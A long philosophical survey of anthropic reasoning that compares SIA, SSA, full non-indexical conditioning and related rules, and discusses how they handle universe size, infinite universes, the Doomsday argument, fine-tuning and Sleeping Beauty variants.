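Avoiding copies doesn't determine which of the top two rows to use. By Neal's generous count, a universe of 10^24 galaxies would have about 10^55 observers, still far too few for a duplicate. Comparing the theories across the whole universe is therefore a single-copy problem, just as it is within the observable part.

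### Size and density

Neal thinks the preference for denser theories is right. His main evidence is the imaginary star-beings, who reach the same answer as SIA and FNC by ordinary reasoning.

Companions of this kind cannot help with questions about the size of the universe. A universe with a trillion times as many stars also has a trillion times as many star-beings, so they would face the same question as we do and find the extreme answer just as odd. Armstrong's imaginary machine in orbit around the early Earth has the same limitation. It could watch a planet on which life never began, but it could not exist in a galaxy that never existed. Neal concludes that intuitions about size are too unclear to count for or against FNC.

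Differences in density can still produce uncomfortable results. In one of Neal's examples, you calculate from Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has a thousand planets like Earth. You think there is about a 9% chance that Einstein's theory would give a different answer, so you repeat the calculation with his theory and get a billion. Since you make mistakes about 10% of the time, the two figures are about equally likely by ordinary reasoning. Under FNC, the billion is a million times more likely, even before you have checked your working.

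Neal replies that a higher density of planets is only one way to make your existence more probable. Life might also begin more easily on each planet, or intelligence might evolve more often. If we have reason to think that intelligent species are not too common, because otherwise we would have met some, these explanations compete and none is favored by a factor of a million. This reply doesn't work for arguments about the size of the universe, since there could be any number of galaxies too distant to affect us without anyone having visited.

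FNC also avoids some absurd conclusions that SIA seems to invite. Because SIA favours theories with more observers, and Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans, SIA seems to favour the theory that bacteria are intelligent. Under FNC, that theory does not become more probable, because intelligent bacteria would not make it any more likely that a human with your memories exists. SIA reaches the same result in two steps. It raises the theory's probability because of the extra observers, then lowers it by the same factor once you take into account that you are not a bacterium.

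Ćirković also revises the thought experiment to separate a universe's size from its number of galaxies. He compares a universe 1,000 times as wide as the part we can see, with galaxies in only a millionth of its volume, with one only ten times as wide but full of galaxies. Both have the same number of galaxies, so SIA should favour neither, although a philosopher who looked only at size would favour the wider one by a million to one. In his final version, the theories predict different densities of observers within our horizon. Limiting the comparison to that region makes it possible to compare finite universes with infinite ones, and Ćirković thinks any treatment of infinite universes needs such a limit.

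He then argues that SIA fails even there, because a trillion trillion trillion observers within the horizon would mean about 10^25 in each galaxy and perhaps 10^15 in each habitable planetary system, which is wildly implausible. But SIA doesn't require anyone to believe this, because it gives weight only to observers who could be you for all you know, and you can see that you don't have 10^15 neighbours.

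### Olum's discount

To keep SIA without the philosopher's conclusion, Olum suggested giving theories prior probabilities inversely proportional to the size of the universe they predict. Theory A then starts at odds of a trillion to one against, and the SIA update brings the odds back to even. This resembles the prior that turns SIA into SSA, but it divides by the size of the universe instead of the number of observers, so it doesn't affect comparisons between theories that differ only in the density of observers.

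Neal finds the discount contrived, but he doesn't think equal priors for the two theories are any better founded. When biologists wonder where eels spawn, they can draw on knowledge of other fish and ocean currents. That knowledge rests on instincts that natural selection has shaped, which gives some reason to trust them. Natural selection has had no opportunity to shape our instincts about whether space is a sphere or a torus. If the torus would have a trillion times the volume, equal priors are as arbitrary as favouring the sphere by a trillion to one.

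A supporter of theory B could also escape the penalty by adding universes. Suppose the revised theory B says there are a trillion universes like the original one, differing only in how chance events turned out. Someone with your memories is then as likely to exist under theory B as under theory A. The extra universes are inelegant, but Neal considers this a minor drawback compared with odds of a trillion to one against theory B.

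Olum himself described an extreme case. A crank claims that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". All reputable scientists think this is nonsense, but the chance that they are all independently wrong is surely greater than 1 in 10^(10^100), so SIA seems to make the crank's theory nearly certain. Olum replied that we already deal with such claims in ordinary life. If a stranger promises to give you $10 tomorrow in return for $1 today, you refuse, which suggests that you put the chance of payment below 10%. You would also refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, so your confidence must fall as the promised sum grows. Ćirković answers that he would happily hand over the dollar for a promise of $10 million.

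FNC handles the crank's theory better. If the copies match in every detail, either all of them include someone with your memories or none do, so adding copies doesn't make it more probable that such a person exists. But if chance events turned out differently on each plane, the theory would gain a huge advantage, just as the revised theory B does.

### When one theory is infinite

An infinite universe contains infinitely many observers with your evidence, so SIA favours it infinitely strongly over any finite universe. Anyone who gives an infinite universe a prior probability above zero therefore becomes certain of it, and no later evidence can change their mind.

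FNC depends on the probability that at least one person has your memories, which can't be more than 1. It is 1 in an infinite universe and effectively 1 in any finite universe large enough that it's practically certain to contain duplicates of you, so FNC doesn't favour one over the other. FNC favours an infinite universe only over smaller ones, and by a finite factor. With 10^12 galaxies and Neal's figures for human memory, the chance that someone with your memories exists is around 1 in 10^(3×10^10), so FNC favours an infinite universe over one of that size by about 10^(3×10^10) to one, which in practice no evidence could overcome either.

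If you count only observers in the observable universe, their number doesn't help you decide between an infinite universe and one with 10^12 galaxies. Both contain a region like ours, so your existence in it doesn't distinguish them.

### Making the total drop out

The rule of Brewer and colleagues avoids the philosopher's conclusion without limiting the region. They call it *Full Indexical Conditioning* (FIC), a term from Neal, who briefly considered the idea and rejected it because he thought it made sense only if each person had some unique "essence" besides their memories. Brewer and colleagues say the random draw is just a way of describing uniform probabilities. They imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories and has no idea which of all the world's observers the user will be.

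Their main example concerns Alice again, who in this version was born in Wales and has only books for company in her cell. She wants to know how the population of Wales compares with that of the United States, but none of her books gives the figures. If each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the likelihood is

(number of Welsh people × ε) × 1 ÷ (number of Welsh people + number of Americans)

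Since ε is a constant, only the Welsh proportion of the two countries' combined population matters. Doubling both populations doubles the chance that Alice exists and halves the chance that the draw picks her if she does, so the total has no effect. If she initially considered every proportion equally likely, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

The same happens with Neal's two universes. The larger one has a trillion times as many people who might be you, but each is a trillion times less likely to be drawn. These factors cancel, so FIC gives even odds whether you count all the galaxies or only those you can see.

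The Doomsday argument still depends on the total number of observers. Only one human can have Alice's birth rank, so a longer future gives her no more chances to exist but increases the number of people she is drawn from. The likelihood is 1/N, Alice's share of all N humans, and Brewer and colleagues accept the traditional argument for humans alone. In a region with many civilisations, each one that lasts long enough has somebody with her rank. The relevant proportion is then the share of all observers who were born that early, which is the same formula as in *Universal Doomsday*. FIC is therefore as sensitive as SSA to whether the region contains other civilisations.

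### Does the reference class still matter?

FIC needs a reference class for its random draw, and Brewer and colleagues argue that this is harmless. Suppose Alice widens the class to include everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The Welsh share of this larger group is the British share of the group multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. So the likelihood appears to have changed only because it now includes the British share, which bears on an additional question. Alice learns about all these proportions at once. The class only has to be large enough for her question. If it contained only Alice, the draw would be certain to pick her, and FIC would become FNC.

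This works when the additional proportion is independent of what Alice wants to know. Otherwise an extra term appears, as Brewer and colleagues show in an appendix. In the sealed-rooms example, widening the class changes FIC's answer just as it changes SSA's. With a million people outside the rooms, FIC favours ten rooms by almost exactly 10 to 1, as SIA does. It isn't clear which class is large enough for the question of how many rooms there are, and Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory of reference classes for later work.

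They also discuss people whom the rule would mislead. About four people in a million were born in Monaco. One of them, knowing as little as Alice, would conclude with probability 3/4 that Monaco has more people than the United States. In Neal's example, an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia, on the opposite side of the Earth from the impact, so you will be the last human to die. By the Doomsday logic, this is evidence that few people have ever lived and that the history books are wrong.

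Brewer and colleagues accept that inference as correct, but expect the historical evidence to outweigh it easily. They add that any statistical method will mislead someone who gets unusual data, and that what matters is that such data are rare. The unlucky people are hypothetical in most of statistics, but here they really exist. This defends the rule as a policy for everybody. It is less reassuring for the Doomsday argument, because if humanity does have a long future, we are among the people the rule misleads, like those in Monaco.

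### Early life and red dwarfs

Brewer and colleagues use FIC to show that two published formulas for what we can learn from life's early start on Earth differ only in which facts are taken as already known. Their likelihood is a product of three factors: the probability that there are any observers, the probability that we live 4.5 billion years after our planet formed, and the probability that life began here after half a billion years. Brewer's 2008 formula contains only the last factor, and favours the best-fitting rate of origins over a very slow one by about 3 to 1. A simplified version of the astronomer David Kipping's 2020 formula also includes the factor for the present date, which raises the ratio to 7 to 1, the same as FIC gives.

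FNC gives a much stronger result, which Brewer and colleagues regard as another case of the philosopher's presumption. It favors the best-fitting rate over a rate of one origin per planet in a trillion years by more than 700 to 1, and this ratio keeps growing as the alternative rate gets lower.

They also consider why we orbit a G star, the Sun's type, when small, dim red dwarfs (M stars) are much more common. Under FIC, the likelihood is the proportion of all observers who live around G stars. Our orbiting a G star therefore favours a theory that puts no observers around red dwarfs by 100 to 1 over one that puts 99% of them there, but only by 2 to 1 over one that divides observers equally between the two kinds of star. Brewer and colleagues stress that the formula counts individuals, not civilisations, so life could begin just as often around red dwarfs if the civilisations there were smaller.

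Under FNC, by contrast, the fact that we orbit a yellow sun is not evidence about whether red dwarfs have inhabitants, because nobody living around a red dwarf could have our memories of a yellow sun.

Red dwarfs also last much longer than the Sun will, so most of their inhabitants may not have been born yet. FIC counts an observer who lives a trillion years from now the same as one alive today. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on when red-dwarf observers live, and Brewer and colleagues conclude that life around these stars could lie mostly in the future. They add that our early date may be weak evidence against this if we expect life to develop at a similar pace around both kinds of star. The result depends on including the future in the region. If the region ended today, later inhabitants wouldn't be counted, and orbiting a G star would be evidence only about red-dwarf observers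 who have already lived.

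## What justifies ignoring everything beyond the region?

Counting only the observable universe keeps copies out of the calculation and also blocks the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion about the size of the universe. Because the restriction has both effects, it needs a justification, and Neal offers the fullest one. His method, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), fails if someone with your memories is certain to exist. As an interim remedy, he proposes ignoring infinity and gives several reasons for thinking this is harmless.

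### Neal's reasons for ignoring infinity

His main reason is that a universe must be enormous before duplicates become likely. He doubts that the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one could matter to questions about the few tens of billions of light-years around us. He expects the infinity either to disappear once physicists understand the theory better or to have little effect on such questions.

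A finite universe can be large enough for anthropic arguments. Neal considers versions of string theory in which physical laws vary between universes. He supposes that there are 10^600 universes, each with 10^350 galaxies, and that each galaxy has 10^10 inhabited planets, each with 10^20 inhabitants at a time and 10^20 generations. That makes 10^1000 observers, which is still far too few to expect a duplicate of any of them. He knows of no anthropic argument in which it seems to matter whether the collection is this large or infinite.

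This is a good reason to think that local questions have the same right answers in an infinite universe as in a finite one. Extra galaxies 10^(10^10) metres away shouldn't make a thermometer on Earth less trustworthy. But under FNC they do, because a reading stops being evidence once somebody is bound to have a false memory of it. The argument therefore counts against FNC as a general rule at least as much as it supports ignoring infinity. A builder can treat the ground as flat because the theory of a round Earth gives almost the same answer over the width of a house. Neal has no theory of the infinite case that would justify his approximation in this way. He says that a truly infinite universe needs some more general version of FNC, and he sees no reason to expect that it would overturn his conclusions.

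Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, thinks that Neal hopes the universe is small enough but doesn't make a convincing case that it is. He adds that FNC itself favours the largest universe under consideration, since someone like you is most likely to exist there. Only a very low prior probability for such universes could prevent this. So anyone who applies FNC and takes infinite space at all seriously will end up believing in a universe where FNC no longer works.

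Neal also points out that nothing outside our past light cone has affected us. If every part of an infinite universe could influence us appreciably, our experience would be a jumble. This generalizes Olbers' paradox, the puzzle that starlight from an infinite universe should make the whole night sky bright. He asks whether regions we have had no contact with should count as part of "our" universe.

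Without contact, people beyond the region can't affect what happens inside it, but you still may not know which of several people you are. In the duplication version of Sleeping Beauty, the woman in Room 2 has no influence on Room 1, yet each Beauty has to take the other into account because she doesn't know which one she is. Putting the second room in a distant galaxy would not change the problem. If our region and a distant one grew out of the same period of inflation, a theory about that period applies to both, whether or not they exchange signals.

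Neal considers whether you could ever hear from a copy of yourself if you became immortal and followed the news from further and further away. You would have to remember that news, and each extra bit of memory doubles the size of universe needed to make an exact copy of you likely. On his figures, your nearest copy is about 10^(10^10) metres away, so a signal from it would take around 10^(10^10) years to arrive (at this scale, the choice of units hardly matters). If you stored one new bit every thousand years, you would by then have about 10^(10^10) bits of memory, compared with perhaps 10^11 today, and anyone who still matched you would be incomparably further away. He concludes that it is hard to imagine duplicates ever having observational consequences.

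He is probably right, especially as light from such distances will never arrive if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. But the question is what you should believe now, while your copies share your memories. Similarly, Beauty has to decide on Monday what to think, even though she will know her room number on Tuesday.

### What the Chinese Room and Newcomb's Problem have to do with it

Neal distrusts extreme assumptions because, in some thought experiments, they conflict with other premises that people go on using. One example is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows the rules of a computer program to produce answers that a Chinese speaker might give. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the person and the room together understand Chinese. Defenders then supposed that the person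 memorises the whole program, and pointed out that psychiatrists have never found a second, Chinese-speaking mind in anyone's head. Neal objects that this person would need to work at least a billion times faster than a real one and have a billion times the memory, so psychiatric records of ordinary people don't show what such a mind would contain.

His other example is Newcomb's Problem. A Predictor who is almost always right shows you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. Many philosophers say you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Neal argues that nobody could predict people so accurately without simulating their brains in detail. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulated person or the real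 one. If you are the simulated one, your choice determines whether the $1,000,000 goes into the second box, so you should take only that box.

This example is awkward for the local argument. In it, the extreme assumption conflicted with the premise that there is only one of you, and Neal solved the problem by taking the copy into account. Armstrong's restriction accepts an infinite universe and then reasons about our region as if each person in it were unique, which looks like the same mistake. Neal avoids it by assuming a finite universe from the start. He warns that anyone who accepts an infinite one must take great care not to subtly assume that individuals are unique. He also recognises that, unlike his two examples, an infinite universe may be real, and so "may ultimately prove unavoidable".

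### Who chose the region?

Suppose space is infinite, and divide it into regions the size of the observable universe. On theory A, one region in a thousand contains someone exactly like you, and on theory B, one in a billion does. The real fractions would be vastly smaller, but the reasoning is the same. You can describe your evidence in three ways.

| Evidence | Probability on A | Probability on B | Favours A by |
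|---|---|---|---|
| Some region contains someone exactly like me | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| The region around me contains me | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| A region chosen without reference to me contains someone exactly like me | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000,000 | 1 million to 1 |

The local argument needs the third description. That argument treats your existence as evidence that people like you arise easily, which works only if the region could have turned out not to contain you. The observable universe doesn't meet this condition because it is defined as the region observable from here, so you are at its center on every theory.

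A surveyor might make the same mistake with telephones. She wants to know whether every house in a remote county has a telephone or only one in a thousand does. If she asks the people who ring her office from their houses, they will all have a telephone in either case, so their answers are no evidence about the other houses. If she instead picks an address from a map, visits the house and finds a telephone, the evidence favours "every house" by 1,000 to 1.

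The difficulty doesn't arise in a universe too small for duplicates. If there were only ten regions, the probability that some region contains someone exactly like you would be about 1 in 100 on theory A and 1 in 100 million on theory B. The first description would then favour A by about a million to one, without anyone having to specify a region. This is why Neal can do without indexical evidence in a finite universe. In an infinite one, a defender of the local argument needs another way to reach the third row.

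One way is to identify the region by its contents other than people. You could choose "the galaxy from which the other galaxies look like this", since an unmanned camera could record that view. Neal uses the view from Earth in a similar way, but notes in a footnote that this works only if the theories agree about the size of the universe, because a larger universe is more likely to contain a galaxy with a matching view. An infinite universe contains infinitely many such galaxies. Some of them contain a copy of you on either theory, so the description no longer identifies a single place that might have been empty.

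You could also choose the region by reference to someone who would have been here anyway, such as Armstrong's orbiting machine or one of the star-beings that Neal imagines in the Sun. Finding people here would be news to such an observer. But an infinite universe has infinitely many star-beings with the same history, and some of them are bound to find people. A star-being's discovery favours the theory on which people are common if it counts itself as a typical star-being, but it learns nothing if it notes only that some star-being made such a discovery.

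Indifference between copies would supply the missing step for the star-being, but not for you. Before you read a thermometer, you and your copies all exist, so you can ask what share of you will see each result. But there was no earlier moment when you and your copies were waiting to find out whether you would exist. Tomasik similarly thinks you can use indifference to infer where you probably are within a given multiverse, but not which kind of multiverse there is. For that, he considers adding a further assumption such as SIA.

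One commenter on *Anthropics in infinite universes* welcomes what the objection treats as a problem, and proposes always centring the region on us, with a radius representing how far we have observed. A radius near zero represents someone who has observed nothing yet, and on this view our own existence is always prior knowledge. But if our existence can never be evidence, that must also hold in problems without copies. The sailor's child would then have to keep the probability of heads at 1/2 and disagree with a mother who has the same information.

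### "This universe" and "some universe"

What an outsider should conclude from your existence depends on how they heard of you, as in Armstrong's two versions of the search for the sailor's child. Philosophers have spent decades on a closely related question about *fine-tuning*, the apparent fact that life would be impossible if some physical constants were slightly different. Some people take fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse, because a single universe would be unlikely to have the right constants, but at least one of many universes probably would.

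Suppose only one of a million possible settings of the constants permits life. The chance that a single universe has this setting is one in a million. The chance that at least one of a million universes has it is about 63%, so the fact that some universe permits life favours the multiverse over a single universe by about 630,000 to 1. The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that we know more specifically that *this* universe permits life. The chance of that was one in a million however many other universes there are, so the fuller evidence favours neither side.

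*Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy* (Schell 2014) reviews the replies to White and explains the dispute with two stories. In Ian Hacking's version, a gambler walks into a casino, sees a double six and concludes that there have probably been many throws that night. This is a fallacy, because earlier throws don't make the one he saw any more likely to be a double six. In John Leslie's version, the gambler waits outside until someone calls him in to see a double six, so he does have evidence of many throws. White thinks we are like Hacking's gambler. He argues that people could not have originated from different matter, so we could not have existed in any other universe.

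The lesson reverses if the gambler wants to know whether the dice are loaded, which corresponds to asking how easily life arises. Suppose that loaded dice give a double six half the time, fair dice give one throw in 36, and the casino never closes. Hacking's gambler should favour loaded dice by 18 to 1. Leslie's gambler learns nothing from seeing a double six, because he would eventually have seen one with either pair, though he could learn something from how long he waited.

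So the local argument needs us to be like Hacking's gambler. If you could only have been born in this region, it might have failed to produce you, and what happened in other regions is irrelevant. White's view would justify ignoring them. Neal cannot easily accept this view, since he identifies people by their memories and calls the idea of a further personal essence "mystical". But he rejects essences only as long as doing so does not lead to implausible results, and the failure of FNC in an infinite universe is arguably such a result.

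Most of White's critics attack his assumption that our universe would exist whether there were one universe or many. Bostrom pointed out that it has the strange consequence that, once you know some universe permits life, learning that ours does would count against the multiverse. Darren Bradley called the assumption "chauvinism of the highest order". If instead every possible universe is equally likely to be among the real ones, ours is a million times as likely to exist if there are a million universes as if there is only one, so the evidence favours the multiverse by a million to one.

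This criticism barely affects the local argument when the theories agree about the size of space, as A and B do, because our region exists under both. It matters a great deal when they disagree, because if a larger universe gives our region more chances to exist, we again get the Presumptuous Philosopher's trillion-to-one odds in favor of the larger universe. Counting only the observable universe avoids this by assuming, as White does, that our region would have existed either way.

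Schell objects that the critics' reply would favour a multiverse just as strongly if every setting of the constants permitted life, so fine-tuning would play no part in it. He introduces his own reply with an urn that holds either one ball or ten. Fair coin flips determined whether each ball is black or white, and whether it is glossy or matte. You receive a glossy white one.

- If someone drew it blindly, it is no evidence about the number of balls.
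- If someone searched for a glossy white ball, it favours ten balls by about 3.8 to 1.
- If someone drew blindly from the white balls only, it favours ten by about 2 to 1. All of this comes from the fact that there was a white ball to draw, and the finish adds nothing.

Schell uses SSA to treat us as a random draw from the observers that exist. The existence of observers then corresponds to the colour white, and the identity of our universe to the finish. In an infinite universe, this makes us like Leslie's gambler. Theories A and B both guarantee observers somewhere, so finding that we exist doesn't help decide between them.

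### Is there a rational way to locate yourself?

These replies mostly assume that some probabilities for being one copy rather than another are more reasonable than others. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies this. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where or when you are. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only *superficially* self-locating, because someone else could wonder how long you had slept and use biology to estimate the answer. If Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and can't tell whether he is the original, his uncertainty is *purely* self-locating, because an outsider who knew everything about both men would have nothing left to wonder about. No process placed "him" in one body rather than the other, so there is none for his probabilities to reflect.

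The usual defence of giving each copy equal probability is that most copies then win their bets, as most people do in the hats example from Azhar and colleagues. Adlam replies that this assumes you care equally about all of them. In her example, scientists make five copies of you and assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. The copies spend a year in a coma, and each gets food in proportion to its number. When they wake, they must all bet on their own number before they can tell how heavy they are. If every winner counts equally, they should bet on 1, because two of the five will win. If they value winnings in proportion to the winner's weight, and the best-fed copy weighs more than twice as much as each of the two worst-fed, they should bet on 10. Neither preference is irrational, and the probabilities just reflect whom the copies care about.

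Adlam is equally sceptical of the principle that you should give copies equal probability when you have no reason to favour one. People give each side of an ordinary die a probability of 1/6, instead of giving "one" and "not one" 1/2 each, because they know roughly how throws work and can check by throwing it. No process like a throw determines which copy you are, so there is nothing similar to learn about. The philosopher David Builes defends the principle on the ground that nothing favours any particular copy. Adlam answers that the reasons for expecting each side of a die happen to balance, whereas there could never be reasons for being one copy and not another. She concludes that the probabilities are unconstrained.

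If Adlam is right, the local argument fails in an infinite universe. Purely self-locating information tells you which inhabitant of the world you are, but not what the world is like. "I am in this region" would be information of this kind, so it should not change anyone's opinion of theories A and B. In a universe too small for copies, your memories alone pick you out, so the uncertainty is only superficially self-locating, and Adlam does not object to ordinary updating. But the local argument depends on the small-universe answer also holding in the infinite one.

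Her view does allow you to ignore your distant copies. She thinks it reasonable, for example, to bet that you are not a Boltzmann brain, because a Boltzmann brain would not last long enough to enjoy its winnings. But being allowed to ignore them does not give you a reason to, and someone else could just as rationally feel sure of being a distant copy. Ignoring them would also not affect the comparison of theories, because you can divide a theory's probability among its inhabitants as you like without changing the total.

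This view has a serious problem. If the universe is infinite, reading a thermometer only tells you whether you are one of the copies who see 2.7 kelvin or one of those who see something else. That seems to be purely self-locating information, so the reading would not be evidence about the temperature. Adlam applies similar reasoning to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. She argues that people in such a world could not use self-locating probabilities to test their theory against the results they see. Bostrom considered such conclusions about ordinary measurements absurd. Anyone who agrees with him has to hold that some ways of locating yourself are irrational, such as assuming that you are the one astronomer in a billion whose instrument has failed.

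Adlam suggests that someone might avoid her conclusions by showing that an apparently pure case is really superficial. To do this for yourself, you would need a description that an outsider could use to find you and nobody else. In an infinite universe with random conditions, any description you could write down of yourself and your surroundings would also fit infinitely many other people.

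## Can the region be extended to an infinite universe after all?

If some rule gave sensible answers for the whole of an infinite universe, there would be no need to justify ignoring distant copies. The main obstacle, which Bostrom's solution also faces, is that a share of an infinite total has no definite value. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, compares the problem to fishing. Some lakes hold mostly large fish and others mostly small ones, and you catch a large fish without knowing which kind of lake you are on. If the lakes are finite, you are probably on one with mostly large fish. But an infinite lake of either kind holds infinitely many fish of both sizes, so dividing the number of large fish by the total gives no definite result.

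### Counting outwards from a point

Armstrong turns his idea of counting inside a growing sphere into a definition in *Anthropics in infinite universes*. Choose a centre and a radius r. Among the observers inside who see Y, find the share who also see X. If this share tends to a limit as r grows, and the limit is the same for every centre, then the limit is the probability:

P(X given Y) = limit, as r grows, of (observers within r who see both X and Y) ÷ (observers within r who see Y)

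Suppose the cosmic background temperature is 2.7 kelvin, space holds an average of one astronomer per million cubic light-years, and one astronomer in a billion misreads the temperature. A sphere with a radius of 100,000 light-years holds about four billion astronomers, so you would expect about four misreadings, but there could easily be two or seven. In a sphere with a radius of 10 million light-years, you would expect about 4.2 million, give or take 2,000, so the share of astronomers who misread the temperature is very close to one in a billion. Moving the centre of this larger sphere by 1,000 light-years replaces less than a ten-thousandth of its contents. As the radius grows, the share therefore approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the centre.

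If the rival theory of 3.1 kelvin were true, the share of observers who measure 2.7 kelvin would tend to about one in a billion, so a reading of 2.7 kelvin counts fully as evidence again. FNC cannot give this answer in an infinite universe.

The result depends on counting in order of distance. Suppose there are infinitely many numbered rooms, with the odd ones painted red and the even ones blue. If you visit them in numerical order, the share of red rooms tends to 1/2. If you instead visit two red rooms for every blue one, in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, you still visit every room exactly once, but the share tends to 2/3. With nine red rooms for every blue one, it tends to 90%. If you alternate between runs of red and blue rooms, each ten times as long as the last, the share of red rooms never settles on a value.

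*Breaking The Fourth Wall*, which defends SIA, points out that odd numbers are denser than primes although there are infinitely many of both. Below a million there are 500,000 odd numbers and 78,498 primes, and the gap widens beyond that. This comparison also assumes an order, since anyone could list the primes and the odd numbers alternately.

Ordering by distance is less arbitrary than most orderings, because galaxies have locations and rooms in a puzzle needn't. But Armstrong notes that "radius" is not defined for relativistic spacetime. The requirement that the centre shouldn't matter can also fail in open space. Suppose a plane divides space into a half where everyone sees red and a half where everyone sees blue. In flat space, the share of red tends to 1/2 from any centre. In open space, most of a large sphere's volume lies near its surface, so the limit depends on your position. If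 you are on the red side, one curvature radius from the plane, the limit is 88% red. (On the DESI figure for the curvature of space, that distance would be about 300 billion light-years.) In this case the definition gives no answer, though it still works in open space if red and blue are evenly mixed.

Armstrong says the definition works as well for "we exist" as for observations of gravity, but applying it to "we exist" needs an extra step. All observers exist, so the share of observers who exist is 1 on every theory. To make existence informative, you have to compare something else, such as the number of people like you per cubic light-year. If people like you are a million times as common on one theory as on another, weighting by density favours the first by a million to one, which is the result the local argument required. But this weighting is an additional assumption that plays the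 same role as SIA in a finite universe. Armstrong calls these "SIA-limit questions" and accepts that using other definitions of probability would mean answering different questions.

### How counting SIA fails

More recently, Armstrong has listed five ways in which ordinary SIA fails because it weights each world by a number of agents.

One of them requires no infinite world at all. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, makes 2^n copies of you. The chance of taking n tosses is 1/2^n, so SIA gives every value of n the weight

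1/2^n × 2^n = 1

The weights add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite, so you cannot rescale them into probabilities. Every possible world here has a finite population, but the expected population is infinite. SIA therefore gives no probability even for the first toss having landed heads.

If two worlds each contain infinitely many of your copies, SIA gives no useful way to compare them. If every conceivable observation also happens infinitely often in both, no observation will help us compare them. Armstrong thinks our universe is like this if it is infinite and random at small scales, so we could never learn anything here using SIA.

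The remaining failure is the one behind the crank's theory of copied planets. Suppose one theory says that the world consists of a thousand exact copies of the world described by another theory. SIA favours the first theory by a thousand to one, although the inhabitants could never detect the difference. If the two theories also disagree about some unrelated fact that nobody can observe, under SIA you should be confident about that too.

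SIA infinitely favors infinite universes, and its supporters sometimes treat this preference as proof that space is infinite. Armstrong replies that the argument counts against SIA, because it tries to show that the world is infinite using a rule that breaks down in infinite worlds.

### Weighting worlds by kinds of agent

Gunter shows that SSA and SIA are special cases of one formula. Your probability of being a particular observer is proportional to the prior probability of that observer's world times the observer's weight. Under SIA, every observer has the same weight. Under SSA, every world has the same total weight, divided equally among the members of the reference class in that world.

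Armstrong rejects removing the infinities by assigning each world an arbitrary finite total. He sees this as giving up, since you would be choosing the answer yourself. His alternative, *distributional SIA*, calculates the total from how a world's agents are spread across different kinds.

The idea comes from what happens when Beauty learns her room number. After tails there are two Beauties, so each had a 1/2 chance of finding herself in Room 1. Ordinary updating would therefore halve the weight of tails when she sees that number. SIA cancels this in advance by doubling the weight of tails beforehand. Now suppose there are several kinds of agent in unequal shares, and call the shares q. With probability q you are of a given kind, and you would then be discovering something that had probability q. On average, the probability of what you discover is the sum of q × q over all the kinds, or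 Σq². Distributional SIA compensates for this average:

weight of a world = prior probability × 1/Σq²

The factor 1/Σq² works as an effective number of kinds.

| Shares of the kinds of agent | Σq² | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| One kind only | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1,000 equal shares | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.9802 | 1.02 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end | 1/3 | 3 |

When all kinds have equal shares, the factor is the number of kinds, as in ordinary SIA. The last row has infinitely many kinds but still gives a finite factor. In the fourth row, a small minority barely changes the factor, so a small proportion of Boltzmann brains would not disturb the result.

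Armstrong's main example is Infinite Sleeping Beauty. There are infinitely many galaxies, each with two rooms, and a single fair coin. If it lands heads, there is a Beauty in Room 1 of every galaxy, and if it lands tails, there is one in every room. Ordinary SIA requires comparing two infinities. Distributional SIA classifies the Beauties by room number. After heads, all of them are in Room 1, so the factor is 1. After tails, half are in each room, so the factor is 2. The weights are 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 2 for tails, which gives heads a probability of 1/3. If a Beauty then learns that she is in Room 1, she multiplies the weight of tails by 1/2, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2. Both answers match SIA's in the finite case.

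The method replaces the original question with one about a typical galaxy, which is easy here because all the galaxies are alike. In a second version, one galaxy in every trillion is faulty and has a single Beauty in Room 1 whichever way the coin lands. Armstrong's procedure is to pick a galaxy at random by density in space, and then pick a Beauty in it. If e is the fraction of faulty galaxies, the shares after tails are 1/2 + e/2 for Room 1 and 1/2 − e/2 for Room 2, and

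Σq² = 1/2 + e²/2

With e at one in a trillion, the answers differ from 1/3 and 2/3 by about 2 parts in 10^25.

### What distributional SIA costs

Armstrong admits that someone has to choose q. The choice makes little difference when faults are rare, but it matters if, say, half the galaxies are faulty. If you pick a galaxy and then a Beauty in it, the shares after tails are 3/4 and 1/4, and the probability of tails is about 61.5%. If you give every Beauty the same chance, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability is about 64.3%. Comparing the density of Beauties, 1.5 per galaxy after tails and 1 after heads, gives 60%.

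A larger discrepancy appears if, after heads, each galaxy's single Beauty wakes in a randomly chosen room instead of always in Room 1. Across all the galaxies, half the Beauties are then in each room, so the factor for heads is 2, the same as for tails. The probability of tails therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though tails still produces twice as many Beauties per galaxy. Labelling the Beauties "first in her galaxy" and "second in her galaxy" would recover 2/3, but the labels would then determine the answer.

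The origin of life resembles the random version, because life would begin in different places in different regions. Armstrong's most general proposal sorts agents by their complete history of observations. In a universe too small for histories to repeat, each person is a separate kind, and the rule is ordinary SIA. In an infinite universe, the shares of histories might be much the same whether life is common or rare. Distributional SIA would then give the two theories equal factors, and our existence would not show that life arises easily. A thermometer reading would still be evidence, since the share of agents who get it differs between theories. Replicating a world a thousand times adds no new kinds, so sorting by histories also removes the preference for differences that nobody can observe.

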